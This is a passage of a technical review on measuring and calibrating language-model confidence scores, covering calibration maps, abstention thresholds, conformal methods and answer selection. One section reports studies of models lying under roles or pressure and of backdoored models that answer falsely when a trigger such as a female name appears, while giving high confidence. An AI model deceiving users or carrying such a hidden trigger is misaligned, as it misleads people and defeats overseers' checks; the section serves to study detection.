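An answer's wording can affect its score more than its correctness does. On TriviaQA, the reference answer scored .114 higher than the first alternative spelling in the dataset's list, although both were right. When the model had answered correctly, its own wording matched the reference answer in 77 percent of cases and the alternative in 18 percent. When Kim and Kang used the alternative spelling as the right answer, it scored .019 lower than the plausible wrong answer.

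The models did assign low confidence to answers that made no sense, averaging .183 when the supplied answer belonged to a different question, compared with .761 for plausible wrong answers. These averages come from different sets of questions, but the gap is large. So confidence drops when an answer doesn't fit the question, but it often fails to distinguish the right answer from a wrong one that also fits.

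Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, found similar behaviour by examining the full probability distribution over confidence values. If a model states confidence as a digit from 0 to 9, for example, this means inserting two different answers to each question and comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the ten digits. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. For Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, most values were close to 0 on all three question sets, so changing the answer usually had little effect on the distribution.

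Their cut-off for "similar" was a divergence of .1, which is looser than it sounds. If a model gives the digit 9 a probability of .9 after one answer and .6 after another, with the rest on 8 both times, the divergence is only about .06. Two results can therefore count as similar even when the difference between them would help to rank answers. But a second test supports their conclusion. When they replaced the answer with padding tokens, which contain no information, the stated confidence of Llama and Mistral models stayed high.

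Telling the models to consider the answer made little difference. For Gemma on TriviaQA, it raised AUROC from .527 to .539. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, with an objective that pushed the two confidence values apart. Gemma's AUROC rose to .774 on TriviaQA, and from .501 to .659 on MMLU, which was not in the training data. In the tests with padding, stated confidence now fell when the answer was missing. This suggests the original models had information about the answer that they didn't use when stating their confidence.

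Another explanation is that an uncertain model accepts whatever the prompt proposes, which Wang and Stengel-Eskin call suggestibility. In their example, a model says it is 90 percent confident that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980, then gives the same confidence when asked about 1990. The same contradiction can arise when a model supplies the answers itself. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) describes how a model might give one answer with 100 percent confidence and then, in a second sample, a different answer with 95 percent.

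A model may also approve an answer because it reuses earlier reasoning instead of checking the question again. Fan and colleagues showed how strong this effect can be, although they measured answers rather than confidence. They asked vision-language models about one image while the prompt still contained the models' earlier reasoning about another.

The old reasoning could still affect some models after they corrected their answer. When Fan and colleagues removed the parts of the new reasoning that supported the corrected answer, the models went back to the old answer 69 percent of the time. Without the old reasoning in the prompt, they gave that answer only 7 percent of the time. Preventing five of the models from reading the old reasoning cut the share of old answers from 39 to 4 percent and raised the share of correct updates from 35 to 54 percent. Telling the models to look again did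 not reliably help. A new prompt with only the question and the answer is therefore a better test than adding "check your answer" to the end of a long conversation.

Three quick tests can show whether a score depends on the answer:

- **Swap the answer.** Score one right and one plausible wrong answer to each question, and count how often the right one scores higher. Using the same spelling conventions for both keeps wording from affecting the result.
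- **Remove the answer.** Replace it with "[no answer given]". If the score stays high, the model is mostly rating the question.
- **Add up the scores.** If only one of several candidates can be correct, their probabilities shouldn't total more than 1. The two birth years total 1.8. A score can pass this test and still be useless for ranking.

### How post-training changes the probabilities

A chat model learns to predict text in pre-training, then learns in post-training to follow instructions and give replies that people or automatic graders prefer. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the pre-trained model was well calibrated and that post-training made its calibration worse. This was an early example of a problem that many later studies discuss.

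A small calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose a model can't tell which of two answers is right, but the first is right 60 percent of the time in cases like this. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the first answer. Pre-training rewards accurate probabilities, so the best value is $p = .6$. Now suppose that post-training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is

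$$.6p + .4(1 - p) = .4 + .2p,$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. The model gets the most reward by always choosing the first answer, and its probability no longer shows that the answer is wrong 40 percent of the time. Real training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so the effect is less extreme.

Other parts of post-training can push in the same direction. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that the reward models used in training often give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not the replies are correct. They also cite *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025), which attributes poor calibration to "preference collapse", in which training for human preferences makes the model give too little weight to other answers that could be right. Xiao and colleagues' remedy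 is more fine-tuning, with calibration as one of its aims.

Post-training and the chat template normally come together, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested them separately. They measured the probabilities of the answer letters on MMLU for each base model, for its post-trained version with the same plain-text prompt, and for the post-trained version with its chat template. The table shows the ECE for each.

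| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .066 | .118 | .167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .057 | .080 | .109 |
| Qwen3 4B | .043 | .240 | .242 |
| Qwen3 30B | .040 | .113 | .137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | .062 | .384 | .421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .103 | .223 | .245 |

On average, post-training raised expected calibration error (ECE) by .131 and accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. The chat template raised ECE by another .027 and accuracy by another 1.1 points. The models therefore answered more questions correctly, but their probabilities became less reliable. Dropping the chat template would recover only a small part of the lost calibration.

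P(True) followed the same pattern, with a higher ECE in all six post-trained models than in their base versions. Stated percentages also got worse after post-training, but they were already poor in the base models, where ECE ranged from .17 to .52, so post-training can't be the only reason that models state their confidence badly.

Tao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about Qwen3 in their study of 80 models. On MMLU-Pro, the post-trained versions had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the base versions for token probabilities, stated numbers and verbal hedges. This improvement held across model sizes. The difference probably comes from what the two studies measured. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues read the probabilities of four letters immediately after the question and included every option. Tao and colleagues scored whole replies, which had to follow a set format. Base models often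 struggle with such instructions, which could worsen their scores. Post-training may therefore damage the probabilities of short answers while making longer replies more informative.

Tao and colleagues also found that models specialised for reasoning made over 20 percent fewer highly overconfident predictions than comparable models without that specialisation. Different kinds of post-training may therefore affect confidence differently.

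When a model's base version is available, a developer can score the same candidates with both versions after the same plain-text prompt. If the two have similar AUROCs but the post-trained model gives much higher scores, post-training has preserved the ranking and only the level of the scores needs correcting. If the post-trained model's AUROC is also lower, its score has lost some useful information. The base model might then be a better filter, although its score doesn't measure the post-trained model's confidence.

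### Answers given under a role or pressure

A model playing a salesperson may deny a product's faults, but that doesn't show how it would answer a neutral question about them outside that role. Its answer to the neutral question is also just an output, though it is often called the model's belief.

MASK, a benchmark for honesty, uses one prompt to give a model a reason to make a false statement and separate neutral prompts to get its answers about the same fact. If the model's statement under pressure contradicts its neutral answers, MASK counts the statement as a lie. A false statement that agrees with the neutral answers counts as a mistake, so the benchmark measures honesty separately from accuracy.

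*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) studied how confident models are in their deceptive answers, using MASK and two other benchmarks. It tested Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash. Some prompts included an instruction to give a false answer. In the others, any deception came from the pressures in the scenario. GPT-5-Nano read each answer and the reasoning behind it, and flagged the deceptive answers. Its flags agreed well with human annotators' judgments (F1 of .916, where 1 is perfect).

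The models gave two ratings with each answer. "Belief" was how likely the answer was to be factually correct, and "commitment" was how firmly the model could defend it if challenged. When models followed instructions to state a falsehood, their ratings averaged between .05 and .12 for belief but between .21 and .52 for commitment. When the prompt also asked for maximum certainty, Qwen's commitment on one benchmark rose from .44 to .85, while its belief fell from .07 to .05.

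A vague question such as "How confident are you?" could measure either quantity. The difference also matters to readers. When annotators compared two deceptive answers to the same prompt, they said in 78 percent of cases that they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment. A confidence question should therefore ask whether the answer is true, not how committed the model is to it.

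Low belief might simply reflect the instruction to lie, so Asad and colleagues also scored the fixed answers in a new context with only the original question and the answer, which is the same idea as a fixed reference prompt. For answers written without instructions to lie, average belief was between .16 and .56 for the deceptive ones and between .77 and .81 for the others. For instructed falsehoods, most of the doubt remained after the instructions were removed. Average ratings from Qwen and GPT-OSS on the benchmark of ethical dilemmas were about .05, almost the same as before. On the other two benchmarks, belief usually rose but stayed below .28.

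The paper's headline results are AUROCs of up to .99 for detecting deception the prompt asked for and .89 for deception it didn't. Both use the belief the model reported alongside its answer, so they don't measure how well scoring in a new context works. The .99 also pools answers from honest and dishonest prompts, so part of it may come from distinguishing the prompts rather than detecting deception. When no prompt contained instructions to lie, the AUROC of reported belief was .884 and .864 for Qwen on two benchmarks, and .716 and .825 for GLM. P(True) from the new context came close only for Qwen on MASK, at .856.

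These AUROCs measure how well low belief identifies deceptive answers, not wrong answers in general. Belief may be high for a wrong answer given without deception, as it is for a learned misconception.

Training can also make models give false answers that get high belief scores. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. Without the trigger, the models were at least 90 percent accurate. With it, the versions of Gemma and Qwen that responded to female names had average belief scores of .84 and .87 for their false answers. For that Qwen model, belief, commitment and token probability all had AUROCs between .45 and .56, so none distinguished false answers from correct ones much better than chance.

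A reference prompt without the trigger might expose these answers, since the same models usually answer correctly without it. This would work only if the developer removed the trigger, perhaps by accident, when writing the plain question. If the trigger were part of the question, it would remain in the reference prompt and could affect every candidate's score.

A developer can test a scoring method on deceptive answers by taking questions the model answers correctly and telling it to give convincing wrong answers. The developer then removes that instruction and scores the right and wrong answers after the reference prompt. If many of the wrong answers still score high, the method can't reliably detect answers that a role or pressure produced. If they score low, the next step is to repeat the test with roles and pressures from actual use, because instructed lies were the easier case in Asad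 and colleagues' experiments.

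## Turning a score into a probability of being correct

A score can rank answers well and still be wrong as a probability. The probe in the Volvo B58 example scored both correct answers below .5, and a summed log-probability isn't on a probability scale. A developer has to convert a score with a calibration map, a function from scores to probabilities, before reading it as "80 percent of answers like this are right".

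### Collecting and splitting the labels

The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect candidate answers from the sources the system will use, in similar proportions. Score them all after the reference prompt and label each one right or wrong.
2. Split them into three parts by question, so that two answers to the same question never land in different parts.
3. Fit the map on the first part.
4. Choose a threshold on the second part, if the system will withhold doubtful answers.
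5. Measure the Brier score, the ECE and the error rate among accepted answers on the third part, once.
6. Keep labelling a small random sample after launch, including answers the system was confident about. Repeat the whole procedure if the model, the chat template or the source of the answers changes.

A developer with a thousand labels might split them into sets of 400, 300 and 300. With fewer labels, the developer can divide the data into ten parts, fit the map from scores to probabilities on nine, and apply it to the tenth. Repeating this for each part gives every answer a probability from a map that was fitted without its label.

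### Five calibration maps

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of a score $s$ by a constant $T$:

$$p = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{s}{1-s}\right).$$

A score of .95 has log-odds of 2.94. Dividing by $T = 2$ gives 1.47, a probability of .81. The software usually picks the $T$ that minimises the log loss, the average of $-\log p$ over right answers and $-\log(1-p)$ over wrong ones. For a closed set of options, it can divide every option's log-probability by $T$ before the softmax, although with three or more options this can slightly change how answers to different questions rank by score.

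Temperature scaling fits only one number, so one or two hundred labels can be enough. But it never moves a score across .5. If the scores average .7 and only 20 percent of answers are right, it can at most push every score towards .5.

Platt scaling adds a second number that shifts all the scores up or down:

$$p = \sigma(a z + b).$$

Here $z$ can be the log-odds of the score or, for a log-probability, the score itself. On the log-odds scale, $a = .5$ and $b = -1$ turn a score of .95 into a probability of .62, and .50 into .27. A few hundred labels are usually enough to fit $a$ and $b$. The curve always has the same S shape, so it fits badly if accuracy rises with the score up to .9 and then levels off, as it might when the most confident answers include popular misconceptions. The sign of $a$ is worth checking, because a negative value means that wrong answers tended to have higher scores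 in the fitting data and the map therefore reverses the ranking.

Beta calibration bends the two ends of the scale separately:

$$p = \sigma(a \log s - b \log(1-s) + c), \qquad a, b \ge 0.$$

The constant $a$ mostly affects low scores, and $b$ mostly affects high ones. When they are equal, the formula is Platt scaling on the log-odds. The formula needs somewhat more data than Platt scaling, and the extra constant helps little if most scores are near one end of the range. All three formulas don't work for scores of exactly 0 or 1, so a stated confidence of 100 percent has to be changed to something like .99 first.

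Isotonic regression uses no formula and instead finds the non-decreasing function closest to the labels in squared error. The six invented answers used earlier to explain AUROC had scores of .30, .60, .70, .80, .90 and .95, with labels wrong, wrong, right, right, wrong and right. The label at .90 is out of order, so the method pools it with the two before it and gives all three their average. The six probabilities are then 0, 0, .67, .67, .67 and 1. With so few labels, the probabilities at the ends are absurd, because a single right answer gives every future answer scoring above .95 a probability of 1. The method is safer with a thousand labels or more, but it still creates ties.

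Binning replaces each score with the accuracy of the labelled answers whose scores fall in the same range. It can fit any pattern, including one where accuracy falls as the score rises. But each bin needs its own labelled answers, and two nearly equal scores on either side of a boundary can get very different probabilities.

Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, compared all of these methods except binning. Their models rated texts for qualities such as politeness, and a rating counted as correct if it was close enough to the human one. They fitted each method on 1,000 labels per dataset. Across 16 combinations of model and score, the average ECE ranged from .19 to .70 before calibration. Platt scaling, beta calibration and isotonic regression reduced it to between .01 and .05, but temperature scaling left it between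 .16 and .34.

Wang and colleagues prefer temperature scaling because the other maps squeezed the scores into a narrow range near the average accuracy. But in their own results, temperature scaling had the worst Brier score of the four maps in every combination, at .22 to .26, and always stating .5 would score .25. It seems to have pushed most scores towards .5 on tasks where well under half the ratings were right. Also, when the score contains little information, a good map should produce a narrow range near the average.

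### What a map can't improve

A map that preserves the order of the scores can't improve AUROC. Isotonic regression and binning can change AUROC slightly by creating ties, but they can't separate two answers with the same original score.

A breakdown of the Brier score, due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, shows which part a map can repair. If the answers fall into bins, then apart from small differences within each bin,

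$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \bar{y}(1 - \bar{y}).$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between a bin's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much the bins' accuracies vary around the overall accuracy $\bar{y}$, so higher is better. The last term depends only on how often the answers are right. A good map brings reliability close to zero and leaves resolution roughly unchanged.

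*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compares eight scores on 10,705 questions answered by a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, which got 81 percent right. One score came from a linear probe on the model's final layer. Three came from text-only classifiers, which predict correctness from the passage, question and answer without access to the model. Laya is a separate small model built to make yes-or-no decisions. The table shows six of the scores before and after Platt scaling.

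| Score | AUROC | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | .88 | .22 | .006 | .16 | .09 |
| Text-only classifier (random forest) | .80 | .30 | .01 | .19 | .10 |
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | .80 | .11 | .01 | .13 | .10 |
| Laya | .74 | .07 | .01 | .13 | .13 |
| Judge's stated probability | .72 | .07 | .01 | .15 | .13 |
| Stated confidence | .57 | .07 | .009 | .15 | .15 |

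The probe would have looked much worse than stated confidence on ECE alone, but it had the best Brier score of all after calibration, because its problem had been the level of its scores. Calibration couldn't improve stated confidence much. Stated confidence took only eight different values across all 10,705 answers, and its Brier score barely beats the .16 of a constant forecast of the average accuracy, which is calibrated but can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

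A badly fitted map can also make calibration worse. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026) fitted Platt scaling on held-out training data. On TriviaQA, the ECE rose from .101 to .232 for GPT-4 and from .090 to .232 for GPT-4o, and the Brier scores also got worse. A mismatch between the fitting data and the test data could cause this, but so could a mistake in the experiment. GPT-4's AUROC on TruthfulQA went from .833 to .914 after Platt scaling, which shouldn't happen with an increasing map because it keeps the scores in the same order. Either way, the comparison on held-out answers would stop a developer from using such a map.

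### Sample size and changes in accuracy

If 80 percent of the 100 answers in a bin are correct, that accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{.8 \times .2 / 100} = .04$, or 4 percentage points. The true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 72 to 88 percent. Halving the standard error takes 400 answers in that bin, which is why ten-bin maps need thousands of labels to be precise.

The same noise affects the test of the map. Suppose a perfectly calibrated score puts 100 test answers in each of ten bins, and every bin has a true accuracy near 80 percent. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about .03 between predicted and observed accuracy. An ECE of .03 on 1,000 answers is therefore no evidence of miscalibration, and a difference between .02 and .03 is no reason to prefer one map to another.

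More labels don't help if the answers change after the map is fitted. Suppose accuracy falls from 70 to 40 percent because the questions get harder, while the scores of right answers and the scores of wrong answers each keep the same distribution. If $\pi$ is the old accuracy and $\pi'$ the new one, a calibrated probability $p$ becomes

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

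A probability of .80 means odds of 4:1. The overall odds of a right answer have fallen from 7:3 to 2:3, which is a factor of 2/7. Multiplying 4:1 by this factor gives new odds of 8:7, or a probability of .53. The ranking hasn't changed, but an answer that used to be four times as likely to be right as wrong is now only slightly more likely to be right.

A developer who knows the new accuracy can apply this formula directly or, with Platt scaling, add $\log(2/7) = -1.25$ to $b$ and leave $a$ unchanged. About 100 newly labelled answers would be enough to estimate the accuracy with a standard error of 5 points. But the correction works only if the two score distributions have stayed the same.

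Alves and Vermeersch tested the probe without refitting it on six other question-answering datasets, where the model's accuracy was 65 percent. Among answers scoring at least .5, 88 percent were right, down from 95 percent in the original test. They say their data can't separate the effect of lower accuracy from that of shifted scores. As a rough calculation, though, the fall in accuracy alone would have reduced 95 percent to 89 if the cut-off had still accepted 76 percent of the right answers and 18 percent of the wrong ones, as it did in the original test.

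So lower accuracy can explain almost all of the extra errors, but not why the cut-off now accepted only 63 percent of the right answers. That share ranged from 94 percent on one dataset to 21 percent on a set of textbook questions, even though the probe still ranked the textbook answers well (AUROC .82). The scores had shifted, and the size of the shift could be measured only with labels from each new dataset.

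### Errors in the labels

A map from scores to probabilities is fitted to a grader's labels, so it reproduces the grader's mistakes. The simplest grader checks whether the answer matches a reference string, which marks correct answers wrong when they are worded differently. Suppose a grader marks 10 percent of right answers wrong and 5 percent of wrong answers right. A group of answers that is 80 percent correct will then appear to be 73 percent correct, and a group that is 98 percent correct will appear to be 88 percent correct. A developer who wants 95 percent accuracy may wrongly conclude that no score threshold can achieve it.

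Small differences in grading have large effects in real data too. The training questions Alves and Vermeersch used had one reference answer each, but the test questions had 1.7 different ones on average. When they graded the test answers against a single reference, the model's accuracy fell from 81 to 74 percent, and the reliability term of the probe's Brier score fell by about half. Much of the probe's apparent underconfidence therefore came from stricter grading of its training data.

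Model graders can recognise paraphrases, but researchers seldom check the graders' accuracy. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers from 2020 to 2026 on uncertainty in generated text. Automated graders produced the correctness labels in 61 of the papers, and only 14 of those 61 compared the grader with human judgements.

To measure how much this matters, they repeated their AUROC ranking of the seven confidence measures with automated graders in place of human labels. They sorted the graders into good, medium and bad by F1 score against the human labels. With bad graders, the measure that had ranked first with human labels often dropped to between fourth and sixth place. For Llama 3.1 8B on ambiguous questions, P(True) had the highest AUROC with human labels, at .79, but averaged .42 with bad graders.

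Grading errors can also make a poor confidence measure look good. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, predictive entropy had the lowest AUROC with human labels (.67), but with bad graders it averaged .96 and usually ranked first. Purely random grading errors would pull every AUROC towards .5, so these errors must depend on something that also affects the confidence measure. That could be answer length, which Ilia and Aziz mention as a known bias in both graders and confidence measures. If a grader rejects long answers, any confidence score that falls with length will look good.

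A grader's type does not reliably predict its quality. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, exact matching was among the bad graders. ROUGE-L, a simple measure of word overlap, was among the three best with a cut-off of .1 but only medium with a cut-off of .3. Even graders with similar F1 scores of .8 to .9 produced noticeably different rankings of the confidence measures.

Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend checking a grader on the task it will be used for. A developer can label 100 or 200 answers by hand, fit or test the score once with those labels and once with the grader's, and see whether the results agree. They found that a small number of human labels was enough to tell good graders from bad. Human labels aren't perfect either. On the two sets that two people labelled, Cohen's kappa was .88 and .75, with the lower agreement on ambiguous questions.

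### Deciding when to abstain

A system that may withhold answers needs a threshold score below which it does so. Coverage is the share of answers it accepts, and risk is the error rate among those. In the six-answer example, a threshold of .70 accepts four answers, one of them wrong, for a coverage of 67 percent and a risk of 25 percent. Raising the threshold to .90 leaves two answers, one of them wrong, so coverage falls to 33 percent and risk rises to 50 percent. A risk-coverage curve plots these pairs for every threshold. On real data, risk usually falls as coverage falls, but the curve can be jagged where few answers remain.

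The curve doesn't say which point to choose. That depends on costs, and Estienne and colleagues set out the standard rule. If a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and withholding an answer costs $\gamma$, then the average cost is

$$\text{risk} \times \text{coverage} + \gamma \times (1 - \text{coverage}).$$

The best policy is to withhold an answer when its chance of being wrong exceeds $\gamma$. If an error costs $20 and a human review costs $2, then $\gamma$ is .1, and the system should accept answers with a calibrated probability of at least .9. Estienne and colleagues average the cost over a range of values of $\gamma$ to replace the area under the risk-coverage curve, which does not account for the level of confidence. When answers are open-ended and costs are weighted evenly, their measure equals the Brier score plus the error rate.

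Many teams instead set an accuracy target for the answers they accept. The next table shows how many answers a team could accept at three such targets using each score from the gated-automation study. It also shows how many the team could accept at a 95 percent target on the six new datasets, with the threshold chosen again for those datasets.

| Score | 90% target | 95% target | 97% target | 95% target, new datasets |
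|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% | 20.7% |
| Text-only classifier (random forest) | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% | 0.3% |
| Laya | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Judge's stated probability | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Stated confidence | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The gaps are much wider than the differences in AUROC. Meeting a strict target depends on the few highest scores, so a handful of confident mistakes can rule out almost every threshold. With the probe, 38 percent of the answers went to a reviewer at the 95 percent target, and 43 percent of those were wrong.

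With the costs above, accepting all of 1,000 answers would cost $3,800 in errors, and reviewing all of them would cost $2,000. If reviewers make no mistakes, using the probe would cost about $1,380 with a 95 percent target and about $1,470 with a 97 percent target. A 90 percent target would cost $2,000, the same as reviewing everything. This target differs from the rule of accepting each answer whose probability of being correct is .9 or above. It keeps accepting answers until their *average* accuracy falls to 90 percent, which lets in many whose own probability is much lower.

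A threshold also needs testing on answers that weren't used to choose it. When Alves and Vermeersch chose thresholds on nine tenths of the data and tested them on the rest, the probe still met its targets. A text-only logistic classifier with a threshold chosen for 97 percent accuracy reached only 94.2 percent, so its error rate was almost twice what was intended. A small test also leaves the true error rate uncertain. If 10 of 200 accepted answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 5 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 9 percent.

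These results come from one small model, and 98.5 percent of the original test questions came from SQuAD, where the prompt includes a passage containing the answer. On the 164 TruthfulQA questions, which had no passage, the probe's AUROC was only .62. The judge was the same 2-billion-parameter model, so a larger judge might do far better. The study scored answers only after the prompt that had produced them, so the probe could accept a very different share of candidates from other sources. Both authors work for Egen AI, a consulting company that funded the study.

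Filtering out low-confidence answers can also distort conclusions drawn from the rest. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5-nano to rate the policy stance of sentences from US central bank minutes, then measured how stance moved with inflation. The slope was .086 with human labels and .048 with all the model's ratings. Keeping only ratings with stated confidence above 90 percent was supposed to remove bad ratings, but it lowered the slope to .026, further from the human-label result.

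### What conformal methods guarantee

Choosing a threshold on a sample gives an estimate of the error rate. Conformal methods choose it in a way that guarantees a bound, whatever the quality of the score. Chen and colleagues studied a version for long replies, which first splits each reply into separate claims and scores each claim. For every labelled question, the software finds the lowest threshold that would remove all the false claims. It sorts these $n$ thresholds from low to high and uses the one in position

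$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where $\alpha$ is the allowed error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 labelled questions and $\alpha = .1$, that is the 90th. The probability that a new reply contains no false claim after filtering is then at least 90 percent. If the formula gives a position greater than $n$, as it does with 50 questions and $\alpha = .01$, there are too few labels for that guarantee, and the method has to remove everything.

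The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the labelled questions and the new one were equally likely to come in any order, as when all are drawn at random from the same pool. The guarantee doesn't cover a new topic, a new source of answers or a change in the prompt. Chen and colleagues found that it was not robust to shifts in the data or to distractors, and concluded that the labelled data has to match actual use closely.

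The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it is an average over all questions, so easy topics can make up for hard ones. An empty reply also counts as factual because it contains no false claims. Applied to single answers, the method limits how often the system shows a wrong answer as a share of all questions, including those it doesn't answer. If it withholds half the answers and shows wrong ones to 5 percent of questions, then 10 percent of the answers people see are wrong. For comparison, the probe's 95 percent target allowed errors in 5 percent of accepted answers, which was about 3 percent of all answers. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting how many replies are not empty and how factual those replies are, because strict settings often left nothing useful.

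In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) use a related method that bounds the expected loss, where loss can be any measure of how bad a reply is. Their guarantee also holds for any scorer, but a worse scorer causes the system to withhold more. Because the confidence figures a model writes out tend to cluster on a few values, the researchers add a random amount of up to .01 in either direction, which lets the threshold fall between tied scores. The guarantee averages over the draw of the labelled data as well as the new question, so a team with an unlucky set of labels can exceed the bound for as long as it uses that threshold.

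### Combining several scores

The scores respond to different things, so a combination might work better than any one of them. The simplest way is to extend Platt scaling to several inputs:

$$p = \sigma(b + w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots).$$

The software fits the weights on labelled answers, so the combined score is also an estimated probability of being correct. A score that nearly duplicates another adds little, and each extra weight requires more labelled answers.

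In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) tested this idea with three sizes of GPT-4.1 on four sets of questions. Their inputs were the model's stated confidence, three measures of how much 20 sampled answers varied in meaning, and the model's record on the 20 most similar past questions. They fitted a logistic regression and a random forest and reported the better of the two. The combination had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 11 of the 12 cases, and the average gain across all 12 was .032. For the largest model on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, its AUROC was .774, compared with .715 for stated confidence and .709 for the best sampling measure.

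Some of that gain came from the past questions. When Mbacke and colleagues left out the sampling measures, combining stated confidence with past results beat stated confidence alone by only .015 on average. On Natural Questions the combination reached .735, so most of the improvement for that model depended on the extra samples. The combination was well calibrated, with an ECE of at most .04. Stated confidence after temperature scaling did about as well or better in many cases, but its ECE reached .183 in one.

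Semantic entropy and the record on similar questions are the same for every answer to a question. Including them in a logistic regression can make the probability more accurate, but only scores that depend on the answer can improve the choice between candidate answers.

Abbasli and colleagues had less success with a weighted average of two scores, one for how often a claim appeared across samples and one from a check of the claim. They set the weight separately for each combination of five models and two datasets. In seven of the ten combinations, one score received all the weight, although in two of those seven this may have been the default for untuned settings. For GPT-4o, the method had a very low ECE of .006 on TriviaQA but .412 on TruthfulQA, where temperature scaling alone did better at .118.

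Combining scores is therefore worth trying when they are already available, but the combination has to beat the best single score on held-out questions. If the system will use a 95 percent accuracy target, the comparison should use that target too, since two scores with the same AUROC can differ greatly in how many answers the system can accept.

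## Using the score to pick answers or to train on them

A score that works well on ordinary answers can fail when a developer uses it to choose among them. Picking the highest-scoring answer favours right answers, but it also favours wrong answers whose scores are too high, and a larger pool contains more of these. Training a model to score high makes the problem worse, because the model keeps producing new answers and training reinforces the ones that score best.

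### Picking the best of many candidates

Suppose a question has one right candidate, and each wrong candidate has a 5 percent chance of outscoring it. The AUROC within the question is then .95, regardless of the number of wrong candidates. With one wrong candidate, picking the highest score gives a wrong answer 5 percent of the time. With fifty wrong candidates whose chances are independent, it gives a wrong answer 92 percent of the time, because the right candidate outscores all fifty with probability $.95^{50} = .077$.

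Assuming independence overstates how often selection fails, because every wrong candidate is compared with the same right answer. If the right answer scores below every wrong one on 5 percent of questions and above every wrong one on the rest, selection fails on only 5 percent of questions, however large the pool. Real scores usually fall between this case and independence, and a pairwise measure doesn't determine where. In *Inside-Out*, for example, the probe's advantage in pairwise ranking was largest for Gemma, but using the probe to pick answers helped Gemma least.

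A probability calibrated on ordinary answers can also be too high for answers selected from a large pool. Suppose 60 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones score above .9. If half of ordinary answers are right, 92 percent of those above .9 are right. But a pool of one right candidate and fifty wrong ones has on average .6 right and 2.5 wrong candidates above .9, so only about 19 percent of those are right. A developer who plans to pick from fifty candidates should therefore fit the calibration map on answers selected from pools of fifty and labelled right or wrong.

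Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence as a Reward*, compared several scores for this kind of selection. For each of 500 mathematics problems, they sampled 16 solutions from Qwen2.5-7B. Their own score is the average probability of the tokens in the final answer, measured after the solution's reasoning, so the context differs between candidates. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by picking the highest-scoring solution and by a vote weighted by score.

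| Score | Highest of 16 | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Judge grade | 64.0 | 78.2 |
| Yes-or-no check | 67.4 | 78.8 |
| Perplexity of the whole solution | 55.8 | 79.0 |
| Final-answer confidence | 72.2 | 79.2 |

A vote without any score solved 78.2 percent of the problems, more than any of the four scores did when used to pick a single solution. Elsewhere in the paper, the same model's ordinary accuracy is 71.2 percent. The sampling settings may differ, but picking the solution with the lowest perplexity seems to have been less accurate than using the model's ordinary answer. A vote works better because one overrated solution can't decide the result alone. Using a score in the vote adds at most one percentage point, or five problems.

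Voting doesn't work when each candidate answer appears only once, as with answers from several outside sources. Du and colleagues tested this case with sets of ten solutions from other models, where only one solution was correct. Selecting by final-answer confidence from the same 7-billion-parameter model found the correct solution 27.1 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for random guessing and 2.1 percent for selecting by perplexity. With a 32-billion-parameter model, final-answer confidence reached 40.2 percent.

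### Comparing answers to different questions

A developer who wants one answer per question only needs the score to rank the candidates within each question. Keeping the best 30 percent of a large collection of answers, perhaps as training data, also requires scores that are comparable between questions. All the candidates for an easy or familiar question can get higher scores, including the wrong ones. Suppose the right and wrong answers to an easy question score .99 and .70, and the right and wrong answers to a hard question score .60 and .40. Picking the highest-scoring answer to each question gives two right answers, but keeping the two highest-scoring answers overall gives one right and one wrong.

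In general, adding a constant that depends only on the question,

$$s'(x, a) = s(x, a) + c(x),$$

leaves every ranking within a question unchanged but can completely change which answers survive a common cut-off. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much this matters. They studied judges and reward models, which are models trained to score the quality of a response, rather than measures of a model's own confidence.

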